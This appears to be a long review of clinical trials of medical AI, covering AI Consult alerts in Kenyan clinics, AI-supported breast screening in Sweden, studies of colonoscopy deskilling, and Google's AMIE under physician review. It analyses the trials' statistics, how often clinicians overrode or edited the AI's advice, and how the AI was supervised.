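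One result favoured the officers without AI. They classified 54% of assessed patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 50% for officers with AI (odds ratio 0.88, interval 0.78 to 0.98). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the AI recognised some of these patients as already having diabetes, so they weren't counted as at risk. The paper's other diabetes figures don't clearly support this. They show 32 diagnosed patients in the AI group and 33 in the comparison group, although they may not include everyone with long-standing diabetes. The difference could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared many outcomes without correcting for the number of comparisons. It may have mattered little in practice, since only 5% to 6% of the people at risk in either group had a diabetes test.

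### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts to see whether the advice was good and what the officers did with it. They rated 49.4% of the advice as definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% as mostly so, and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. They were neutral about the rest.

Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these encounters. The panel judged that 71.6% of officers were not justified in their decision about whether to follow it.

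| What the officer did | Encounters | Justified | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed part of it | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 1,000 | 284 | 716 |

The right to override AI is supposed to protect patients from its mistakes. In this sample, the panel thought officers had good reason to reject the advice in 18 encounters and no good reason in 214. The officers' review probably made decisions worse here, since rejecting good advice seems to have done more harm than catching mistakes did good. Algorithm aversion may partly explain why officers rejected good advice. But Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, which leaves little time to reconsider a plan.

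The panel may have been too harsh. It judged the officers from their notes, but an officer might have known that the patient couldn't afford a test or had refused to go to hospital. The panel's doctors also saw the AI's advice before deciding what the officer should have done, so it could have influenced them. Most of the unjustified decisions were cases of partial compliance, and the figures don't show how serious the missing parts were. An officer who corrected a dangerous dose but didn't record a follow-up date could fall into the same category as one who recorded the date but didn't correct the dose.

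The sample also included only red alerts, where the AI had flagged a serious problem, so it doesn't show how often officers were right when the AI flagged none. The results also don't support letting the software act without the officers. If all 1,000 recommendations had been carried out automatically, about 42 patients would have received unsafe or inappropriate care, and the AI's advice depended on histories and examinations that the officers had recorded.

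The results suggest that a clinic shouldn't treat an override button alone as oversight. It could ask officers for a short reason whenever they leave a red alert unresolved, and have a senior colleague check a sample. A reason such as "Patient already has this drug at home" would give the colleague information the AI lacked, whereas a blank or careless one would suggest that nobody had considered the advice. The Kenyan studies did not test this. Because it would add work to short visits, it would probably suit only the most serious alerts.

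### Why better decisions might not show up in patients' health

Even if AI Consult did improve decisions, the trial could easily have missed the effect on patients, because treatment rarely failed. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. They say that failures were less common than expected, but the rate without AI was 2.0%, as they had assumed. The problem was instead that they had planned for AI to halve the failure rate, which is a large effect to expect from software that gives advice.

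Suppose that the true effect is a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, about what the adjusted result suggests. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and 7.84 comes from the usual significance threshold of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The formula gives about 10,800 patients per group. Patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results, so each adds less information. The trial's sample size calculation included a factor of 1.5 to allow for this. Applying the same factor here gives about 32,000 patients in total, more than three times as many as the trial enrolled.

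Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, with 14 in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group. These are far too few to show whether the AI raised or lowered the risk. Agweyu and colleagues say a trial of these outcomes could need more than 100,000 patients, and co-author Bilal Mateen told Michigan Public that about 139,000 would be needed to detect a meaningful difference. The reviewers did not attribute any death or admission to AI Consult, but the trial was too small to rule out rare injuries.

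Most patients also had illnesses that were likely to improve whatever the officer did. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and the trial excluded anyone who needed emergency treatment on arrival. If an officer prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic for a cold, the patient will usually be well two weeks later. The prescription is still a mistake, because it costs money and contributes to antibiotic resistance.

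Other benefits might appear only after the 14 days. Without the alert, the baby with the heart defect could have recovered from his cold and counted as a success. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes over years, so a two-week trial would miss almost all of that benefit.

Patients' reports can make worse care look better. In the 2025 study, patients who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think this depends on whether patients felt they had got the medicine they needed. A clinic that judged its officers by how many patients went elsewhere might therefore reward unnecessary prescriptions.

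The comparison group may also have benefited from AI indirectly. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in mostly the same clinics, and many of Penda's clinicians had used the first version of AI Consult the year before. If they remembered what they had learned from it, the difference between the groups would be smaller. Officers in the trial had no extra incentive to follow the alerts. Penda's clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so AI Consult might do more good in clinics that have neither, provided they could get clinicians to use it.

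### Certified software that saved time

A trial reported in September 2026 found a different kind of benefit. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a preprint on Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based system. The system has held the European Union's CE mark, which allows its sale for medical use, since March 2025. Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues randomly assigned 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three vignettes with or without the system. The vignettes involved rare inflammatory diseases, and only about a quarter of the doctors specialised in rheumatology.

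Doctors with Prof. Valmed took an average of 94 seconds per case, while doctors without it took 206. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the others. They included the right disease among their top three more often (49.2% against 39.2%), but that difference could be due to chance.

Prof. Valmed alone was also right 33.3% of the time. Unlike GPT-4 in the American diagnosis trial, it was no more accurate than doctors using their usual resources, so even doctors who worked with it perfectly might not have done much better. But the study used only three cases, so the result depends heavily on which diseases the researchers chose.

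The time saved would be valuable in a busy clinic, but the doctors became more overconfident. Before using Prof. Valmed, they were right in 22% of cases and rated their confidence at 39% on average. Afterwards, they were right in 33% and rated it at 57%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 17 to 24 percentage points. A doctor who is confident in a wrong answer may not order the test that would correct it.

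AI doesn't always make diagnosis faster. *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier trial with some of the same researchers, found that students with an LLM were more accurate than both students without one and the LLM alone, but took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the other students. AI Consult did not save time either. In the 2025 study of AI Consult, visits took about three minutes longer with the tool. Some of the extra time probably went on dealing with alerts, since the difference was largest when the software had run the most checks. In the randomised trial, the median consultation was 11 minutes in both groups.

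## AI in breast screening and colonoscopy

Researchers have tested image-reading programs on far more patients than they have tested AI Consult on. In a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found more cancers than those without it and did much less reading. In Poland, after clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy, experienced doctors working without it found fewer bowel growths than they had before. Researchers disagree about whether AI caused that decline.

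### How a risk score decides who reads an image

Breast screening uses X-rays called mammograms to look for cancer in women without symptoms. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each examination, but several countries struggle to find enough radiologists, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes. A second reader can catch a cancer that the first missed. But more than 99% of the women screened have no cancer, so most second readings only confirm a normal result.

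The Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), tested whether AI could identify which mammograms were worth reading a second time. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) describes the trial's four sites in southwest Sweden.

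In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see every score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could also see marks on the suspicious parts of the image. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

About 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. For every 1,000 women, that means roughly 900 single readings plus two readings for each of the 100 highest-risk examinations. The total is about 1,100 readings, compared with 2,000 if every examination were read twice. That is a 45% reduction, close to the 44.2% that the trial measured.

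The score therefore determines how many radiologists look at each image, but at least one always does. If the AI gives a cancer a score of 3, the single reader can still notice it and call the woman back. That check is necessary because Transpara alone misses some cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that Transpara correctly classifies most of the cancers found at screening, but only about half of those that appear between screening rounds.

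The same paper describes another arrangement, from the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score could send the image to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything. This protects the radiologists' independence, and it performed better than conventional reading. However, it needs two radiologists for every image, so it doesn't save the reading time that MASAI did.

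### More cancers found at screening

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sánchez, who summarises all three MASAI papers, gives the ratio of the two detection rates as 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). In an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. The false-positive figures come from that analysis and count women whom radiologists called back for more tests but who did not have cancer.

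A screening programme that drops most of its second readings might miss cancers that show up later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. They had decided in advance that AI would pass if it raised the rate of these cancers by less than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was just below the limit of 1.20, so AI passed narrowly.

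That interval is also compatible with no change. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying the trial "was not powered to show superiority", although they think AI may have found some important cancers earlier. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but these comparisons were descriptive.

Sensitivity, the share of all the cancers that screening caught, rose more clearly. In the table, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 appeared later, so sensitivity was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if no fewer appear afterwards. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000.

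Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or later, in which case AI gave the women earlier treatment. Others might never have caused symptoms, and finding these is overdiagnosis, which exposes women to treatment they don't need. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel argues that the benefit is probably genuine, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers grow slowly and might never cause symptoms. If AI mostly found cancers earlier, fewer should turn up in the AI group at the next round of screening. Sánchez notes that none of the three papers measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

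Radiologists in ordinary screening programmes have also found more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and called back about the same share of women. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the women or the radiologists could explain part of the gain.

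### What happens when the score is wrong

The MASAI results seem hard to reconcile with the 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong AI suggestions nearly halved the accuracy of even the most experienced radiologists. Sánchez's 2026 review also concludes that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

Dratsch and colleagues made the AI give wrong answers far more often than a screening programme would accept. Their radiologists also rated how suspicious an image looked, whereas the Swedish radiologists decided whether to call a woman back.

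The interval cancers provide an indirect test of automation bias in real screening. A radiologist who sees a low score might look less carefully, and in MASAI no second radiologist would then read the image. If this had happened often, interval cancers should have risen, unless AI prevented as many misses elsewhere. The trial can't rule out that some women were harmed in this way while more benefited. A screening programme could investigate by having radiologists reread, without seeing the scores, the low-scoring mammograms of women who later had interval cancers. If they often spotted the cancer, the low score may have misled the first reader.

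### Polish doctors before and after AI

The MASAI results don't show how well radiologists would read mammograms without AI after getting used to it. A colonoscopy study looked at that problem. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can watch the video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that using AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points.

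Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021. After that, the system turned on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers looked back at colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

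| Share of colonoscopies with an adenoma | AI off | AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the clinics introduced AI | 28.4% (226 of 795) | – |
| Afterwards | 22.4% (145 of 648) | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

After AI was introduced, the detection rate in colonoscopies done without it fell by 6.0 points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection was then about 3 points higher with AI than without it, but both rates were lower than the doctors had achieved before they had AI. If AI caused the fall, comparing only the later colonoscopies would overstate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit in this way, because their comparison groups included doctors who were already used to it.

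Most of the lost detections seem to have involved less advanced growths, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that doctors missed a larger number of dangerous ones. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies. Doctors found six cancers before and eight afterwards, but these numbers are too small to be reassuring by themselves.

### Whether the doctors lost skill

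Patients in the later period were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are much more common in older people. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. At those rates, the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to explain the whole drop in detection, far more than a three-year change in median age suggests. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found lower odds of detection in the later period (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

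A change in why patients had colonoscopies is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, soon after the clinics introduced AI. This freed appointments for patients on the waiting list, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have been less likely to have adenomas than those the clinics had seen first. The researchers couldn't fully adjust for this because 37% of cases had no recorded reason for the colonoscopy.

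Workload is another possible cause. The doctors did many more colonoscopies of the kind the study counted, but they may not have been busier overall, because these patients were given appointments previously used for screening. Data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera would help, but the researchers had none.

The results with AI switched on also complicate the deskilling explanation. If doctors had lost only their unaided ability, AI should have kept their detection rate at the earlier 28.4% or raised it. The rate with AI was 25.3%, although the difference could be due to chance. A change in patients would explain why the rates with and without AI were both lower, as would a general loss of attention that AI only partly made up for.

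Detection rates fell at all four clinics, and fell most at the two that started with the highest rates. Those high starting rates may have been partly luck, in which case they would probably have dropped anyway. That could explain the larger drops at those two clinics, but it doesn't easily explain why rates fell at all four.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that these doctors' abilities were unlikely to change much in that time, to dismiss other gradual changes as a cause. The same reasoning makes true deskilling less likely. The doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without AI, which the researchers also consider. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on. If attention was the problem, a reminder might fix it without the retraining that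 lost skill would require.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating algorithm-assisted human decision-making over repeated algorithm exposure*, define the quantity that a better study would measure. They call it the skilling effect:

skilling effect = unaided result after using AI − unaided result at the same time without ever having used AI

In Poland, the detection rate after doctors started using AI was 22.4%. Nobody knows what the same doctors would have achieved that winter if they had never used AI, so Budzyń and colleagues used the autumn's 28.4% for comparison. If the new mix of patients would have lowered the rate to 25% anyway, the skilling effect would be −2.6 points instead of −6.0. Clinics that didn't introduce AI that winter could have provided the missing comparison.

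To measure the effect properly, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some doctors to use AI throughout, others never to use it, and the rest to start or stop at different times. Such designs are still unusual. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance they reviewed, in medicine and elsewhere, only 51 accounted for how people change as they use an algorithm repeatedly.

### Later studies from Japan and Norway

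Sánchez's search in summer 2026 found only the Polish study of deskilling, although at least two other studies had already measured unaided detection. A Japanese team led by Okumura followed doctors at one hospital for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that unaided detection did not fall after the hospital introduced AI, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The team included developers of the AI system. Doctors might also have improved enough through ordinary practice over the three years to hide some loss of skill.

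*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter published in February, interprets the Japanese data less favorably, suggesting that AI distracts doctors with tiny growths. Doctors found larger adenomas more often without AI, and invasive cancers more than twice as often. Such distraction would be a serious harm, but it is a separate problem from doctors losing skill because it happens while they are using AI. The patients were matched but not randomly assigned, so the group without AI might have had more cancers to find.

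*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of the question, carried out in Norway. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

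| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, who resemble the Polish ones, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland, so the trial doesn't rule out meaningful deskilling.

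The study might also have missed a change in how often doctors found the smallest growths, because it did not count them. AI did not improve the experienced doctors' results, perhaps because they gave it little attention. If so, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors had been in the study for almost two years on average by the last phase, so practice could have offset any loss of skill.

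Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the decline might disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Japanese results don't fit this explanation easily, because those doctors were also still using AI and their unaided detection did not decline.

The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is weak. One study found a decline, which has several other plausible explanations, and two other studies did not find one. Budzyń and colleagues, who reported the decline, called their paper hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials when they replied to letters about it in December 2025.

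### Keeping the ability to work without AI

Some doctors doubt that every old skill is worth keeping. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. He says technology has since made open surgery unnecessary for many complications. Colonoscopy still requires the older skills, because a doctor has to steer the camera to every part of the bowel and notice growths that the AI doesn't mark, and because the system can fail or be unavailable.

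*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), one of the letters, argues that doctors naturally practise a task less when AI does it reliably, and that this is harmful only if hospitals let essential skills disappear. It recommends regular practice with AI switched off, separate records of performance with and without AI, and software that shows its uncertainty. It also recommends teaching doctors about AI, as the Pakistani courses did.

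The Polish study unintentionally tested the simplest kind of AI-off practice, which is alternating between work with and without AI. After the clinics introduced AI, the doctors worked without it in almost half of the colonoscopies that the researchers counted, yet their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, alternating did not prevent it. Planned sessions without AI might work better if someone reviewed the video afterwards and showed the doctor what they had missed, but neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study tested this.

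Tracking unaided performance is practical, since Norway already collects detection figures in a national register, but one doctor's rate varies a lot by chance. By the formula used earlier for the Kenyan trial, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before introducing AI and another 820 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. The Polish doctors averaged 34 each in the period after AI was introduced. A hospital would therefore do better to combine its doctors' results, and to treat one doctor's bad quarter as a reason to watch some of their procedures, not as proof of deskilling.

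Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend that trainees have periodic sessions without AI and formal tests of competence. They worry that beginners will wait for the AI's box to appear and never learn to search the bowel systematically. Some educators would go further and have trainees learn without AI first.

A small Polish study is a reason to be cautious about that rule. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each then did 1,000 colonoscopies without AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5% compared with 7.1%), which are flat and easy to miss, and seemed to spend longer looking.

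AI may have taught these trainees what to look for, or the three doctors who used it may have been more careful to begin with. With 6,000 patients, chance differences between patients probably don't explain the difference in detection. But there were only six doctors, and the researchers did not randomly assign them to train with or without AI. They also didn't test whether trainees should start without AI and add it later. A fair test would randomly assign many more trainees to start with or without AI, supervise both groups the same way, and then measure how well they all work without it.

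## Google's AMIE, where a doctor reviews what the AI has written

AI Consult checks notes that a clinician types after talking to the patient. The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), which Google describes as a research system, interviews the patient directly in a text chat. It can then write the note and the plan for a doctor to review. If the doctor never speaks to the patient, everything the doctor knows about the case depends on what AMIE asked and what the patient typed.

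The first version of AMIE only made diagnoses. Google trained it partly on simulated conversations between doctors and patients across many specialties. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature* in 2025, reports that AMIE diagnosed more accurately than primary care doctors in 159 scenarios in which actors played the patients.

### How AMIE writes a plan

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE that also plans treatment over several visits. This version has two components, both built on Google's Gemini models. One talks to the patient, replying within a few seconds, and keeps a running summary of the patient's history and a list of possible diagnoses. The other takes up to a minute to write a plan, using a library of 627 British clinical guidelines.

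The library is too long for the model to read at once, so the planning component works in steps:

- It writes up to five search queries about the patient and retrieves the closest matches, about six guidelines on average.
- It reads those guidelines in full and drafts four plans.
- It merges the drafts into one plan and cites guidelines for its recommendations.

For the breathless woman, the search might return guidelines on heart failure and kidney disease. AMIE could then use both to choose a drug that clears fluid and schedule the blood tests her kidney disease requires. But if she never mentions her kidney disease, the search is unlikely to retrieve the kidney guideline, and the plan may omit those tests.

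### One hundred scenarios with three visits each

Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors from Canada and India, who had a median of nine years' experience. Actors played 100 patients over three visits each, with new symptoms and test results at the later visits. Each actor went through a scenario once with AMIE and once with a doctor, using the same text chat both times. Specialists rated the plans without knowing whether AMIE or a doctor had written them.

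At the first visit, the specialists judged 88% of AMIE's plans and 74% of the doctors' appropriate overall. The difference was no longer significant at the later visits. AMIE's treatment recommendations were more precise at all three visits (94% against 67% at the first) and followed the guidelines more often. The doctors did slightly better at avoiding inappropriate tests at the later visits, though that could be due to chance.

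These figures come from the March 2025 preprint, which tested a version built on Gemini 1.5 Flash. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper in June 2026. Nature Asia (2026) reports the same general finding, that AMIE matched the doctors in management reasoning and was more precise. It adds that AMIE needs more work before it is ready for clinical care.

The preprint also tested knowledge of medicines with 600 multiple-choice questions. On the harder questions, AMIE beat a group of primary care doctors. But even on the easier ones, with drug information available, AMIE got only 73.8% right and the doctors 67.4%. A doctor checking AMIE's prescriptions from memory would therefore miss some mistakes, and a doctor who looked the drug up might too.

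### Why the text chat may have handicapped the doctors

As in the tests of o1, the doctors couldn't see or hear the patient, so they wouldn't notice, for example, that the breathless woman couldn't finish a sentence. Typing a question also takes a doctor longer than asking it aloud, while AMIE can produce a long, courteous reply in seconds.

The doctors also had to write out their plans in a questionnaire, where brief answers may have lost marks, as in the o1-preview study. This could explain some of AMIE's lead in precise treatment. The guidelines may also have put the doctors at a disadvantage, because doctors in Canada and India may know their local guidelines better.

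The referees' comments, which *Nature* published as a *Peer Review File*, raise doubts about the comparison. One referee read two sample scenarios and thought the doctor in one of them had jumped to a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis without asking enough questions. If many of the doctors took such poor histories in the chat, AMIE's win over them is weak evidence of how it compares with doctors in a clinic. The researchers later agreed to release all the scenarios.

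Another referee questioned how much AMIE's special design contributed. In a simulation that used AI in place of the actors, the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash without AMIE's additions performed substantially better than the older AMIE. As with MAI-DxO, much of the ability seems to come from the underlying LLM. Hospitals might soon get similar plans from general-purpose models, but they would still need a safe way to review the plans.

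### A doctor approves the advice before the patient sees it

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a setup in which AMIE takes the history but doesn't tell the patient what they may have or what to do about it. A doctor reviews AMIE's conclusions later, so no doctor has to be available during the chat.

This version, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, asks general questions first, then more specific ones to distinguish between the most likely diagnoses. It summarises the patient's answers, asks for corrections, and explains that a doctor will review the conversation. A separate component checks every message before the patient sees it and tries to remove any individual advice. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities.

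AMIE then writes a note covering what the patient reported, any measurements or test results, the likely diagnoses and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. The doctor can edit the note and message, which appear next to the full transcript. The doctor then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested this arrangement with 60 scenarios played by actors. They compared AMIE with 20 early-career primary care doctors and with a group of 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision. AMIE and both groups had to withhold individual advice and write the same kind of note. Twenty doctors with more experience reviewed the drafts without knowing who had written them, and a separate panel of 19 doctors rated the results.

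| | AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Panel rated the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

AMIE did best on diagnosis and overall quality, but the task suited it better than it suited the clinicians. Doctors usually give advice as they talk to patients, and these clinicians had no training in withholding it or consulting by text. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the results to judge how well clinicians work in practice. An AI program, not the panel, scored the first-choice diagnoses. It also scored AMIE's plans as covering only 38.5% of the next steps listed in the scenarios, compared with 32.9% and 34.1% for the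 two groups of clinicians.

Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation took in an earlier AMIE study. The saving could be smaller compared with a spoken visit, because typing is slow. The reviewers found the work demanding, and they spent slightly longer on AMIE's cases than on the clinicians', probably because AMIE's notes were longer.

### Whether the doctors' edits helped

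The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. By comparison, edits improved the diagnoses in 12 of the early-career doctors' cases and 10 of the cases handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants. When a draft is better, a reviewer has fewer errors to correct and is more likely to change something that was already right, as in the earlier calculation of when a doctor's review improves on the AI alone. Chance could also explain some of the difference, because drafts that happen to score unusually well have more room to drop.

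Reviewers' edits to AMIE's plans tended to make the choice of tests worse and the follow-up advice better. Reviewers often shortened AMIE's notes or removed the explanation of the diagnosis, and the panel may have given lower marks for these cuts even when the care stayed the same.

Reviewers also made corrections that the ratings may not fully reflect. One of AMIE's notes missed the patient's pain in the upper right of the abdomen and therefore called gallbladder inflammation less likely. A reviewer can catch that mistake by comparing the note with the transcript. Vedadi and colleagues say that reviewers consistently corrected invented or misremembered details like this, which were about as common in the clinicians' notes as in AMIE's. Such a correction could matter more to a patient than several wording changes that lowered the score.

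The final decisions were still poor. The panel judged the reviewer's decision appropriate in only 50% of AMIE's cases. In 43.3%, it thought the reviewer had not edited the message to the patient properly, and in 6.7% there was too little information. Decisions about the clinicians' cases were appropriate less often, at 40% for one group and 28.3% for the other. The reviewers had no specific training in this kind of oversight, so practice might help. But the study gives no reason to assume that a draft is safe because a doctor approved it.

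### One hundred patients in a Boston clinic

AMIE's first test with real patients in a clinic had much closer supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. AMIE used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations and the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the rest. Unlike the version that withheld advice, it told patients about possible diagnoses, which it presented as topics to discuss with their doctor.

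A doctor watched each conversation live through a shared screen. Seven doctors took turns, and had to stop the chat if:

- someone seemed at immediate risk of harm
- the conversation with AMIE caused the patient significant distress
- AMIE's replies could lead to clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

The watching doctor also spoke to every patient afterwards to answer questions and correct mistakes.

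The doctors never had to stop a conversation, but they commented on three. In one, the doctor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. In another, the doctor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, AMIE had said an operation was still to come when it had already happened.

Even with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%, which would be a serious problem for a service with thousands of patients. The clinic had also excluded people who needed emergency care, were known to be pregnant or had a mental health complaint, so AMIE was not tested on some of the most dangerous situations. Two patients turned out during the chat to have a pregnancy-related or mental health concern that was not the recorded reason for their appointment, and the researchers excluded both from the 100.

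Live supervision lets a doctor question the patient before a mistake causes harm, but it occupies the doctor for the whole chat. Vedadi and colleagues describe an approach that takes less of the doctor's time. With Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, a general practitioner rates each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. A doctor must still be available, and a patient may act on a bad reply before the doctor corrects it.

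### How AMIE compared with the clinic's doctors

Ninety-eight of the patients went on to see a doctor or nurse practitioner at their appointments. Eight weeks later, three doctors used the medical records to decide each patient's most likely diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis in 88 cases (90%) and ranked it first in 55 (56%).

The 90% figure may overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it often rested on the judgement of the clinician who saw the patient. The researchers had sent that clinician AMIE's list before the appointment. If the list influenced the clinician, AMIE would get credit for a diagnosis it had suggested. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed.

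Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how safe and appropriate the plans were. The clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians could examine the patient, open the medical record and read AMIE's conversation. AMIE had only the chat, and a system that can't listen to the breathless woman's lungs has more reason to order several tests.

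The blinding only partly worked. The raters offered a guess about who had written the answers in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right (59% of all cases). To hide the source, the researchers also cut both lists of diagnoses to the length of the shorter one, usually the clinician's. This removed some of AMIE's less likely suggestions, including any that might have led to unnecessary tests.

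### What patients and clinicians thought

Patients became more positive about AI after talking to AMIE, and remained so after their appointment. Most would use it again, and those interviewed said it helped them organise their thoughts. But fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. They knew a doctor was watching, which may have made them feel safer than they would with AMIE alone.

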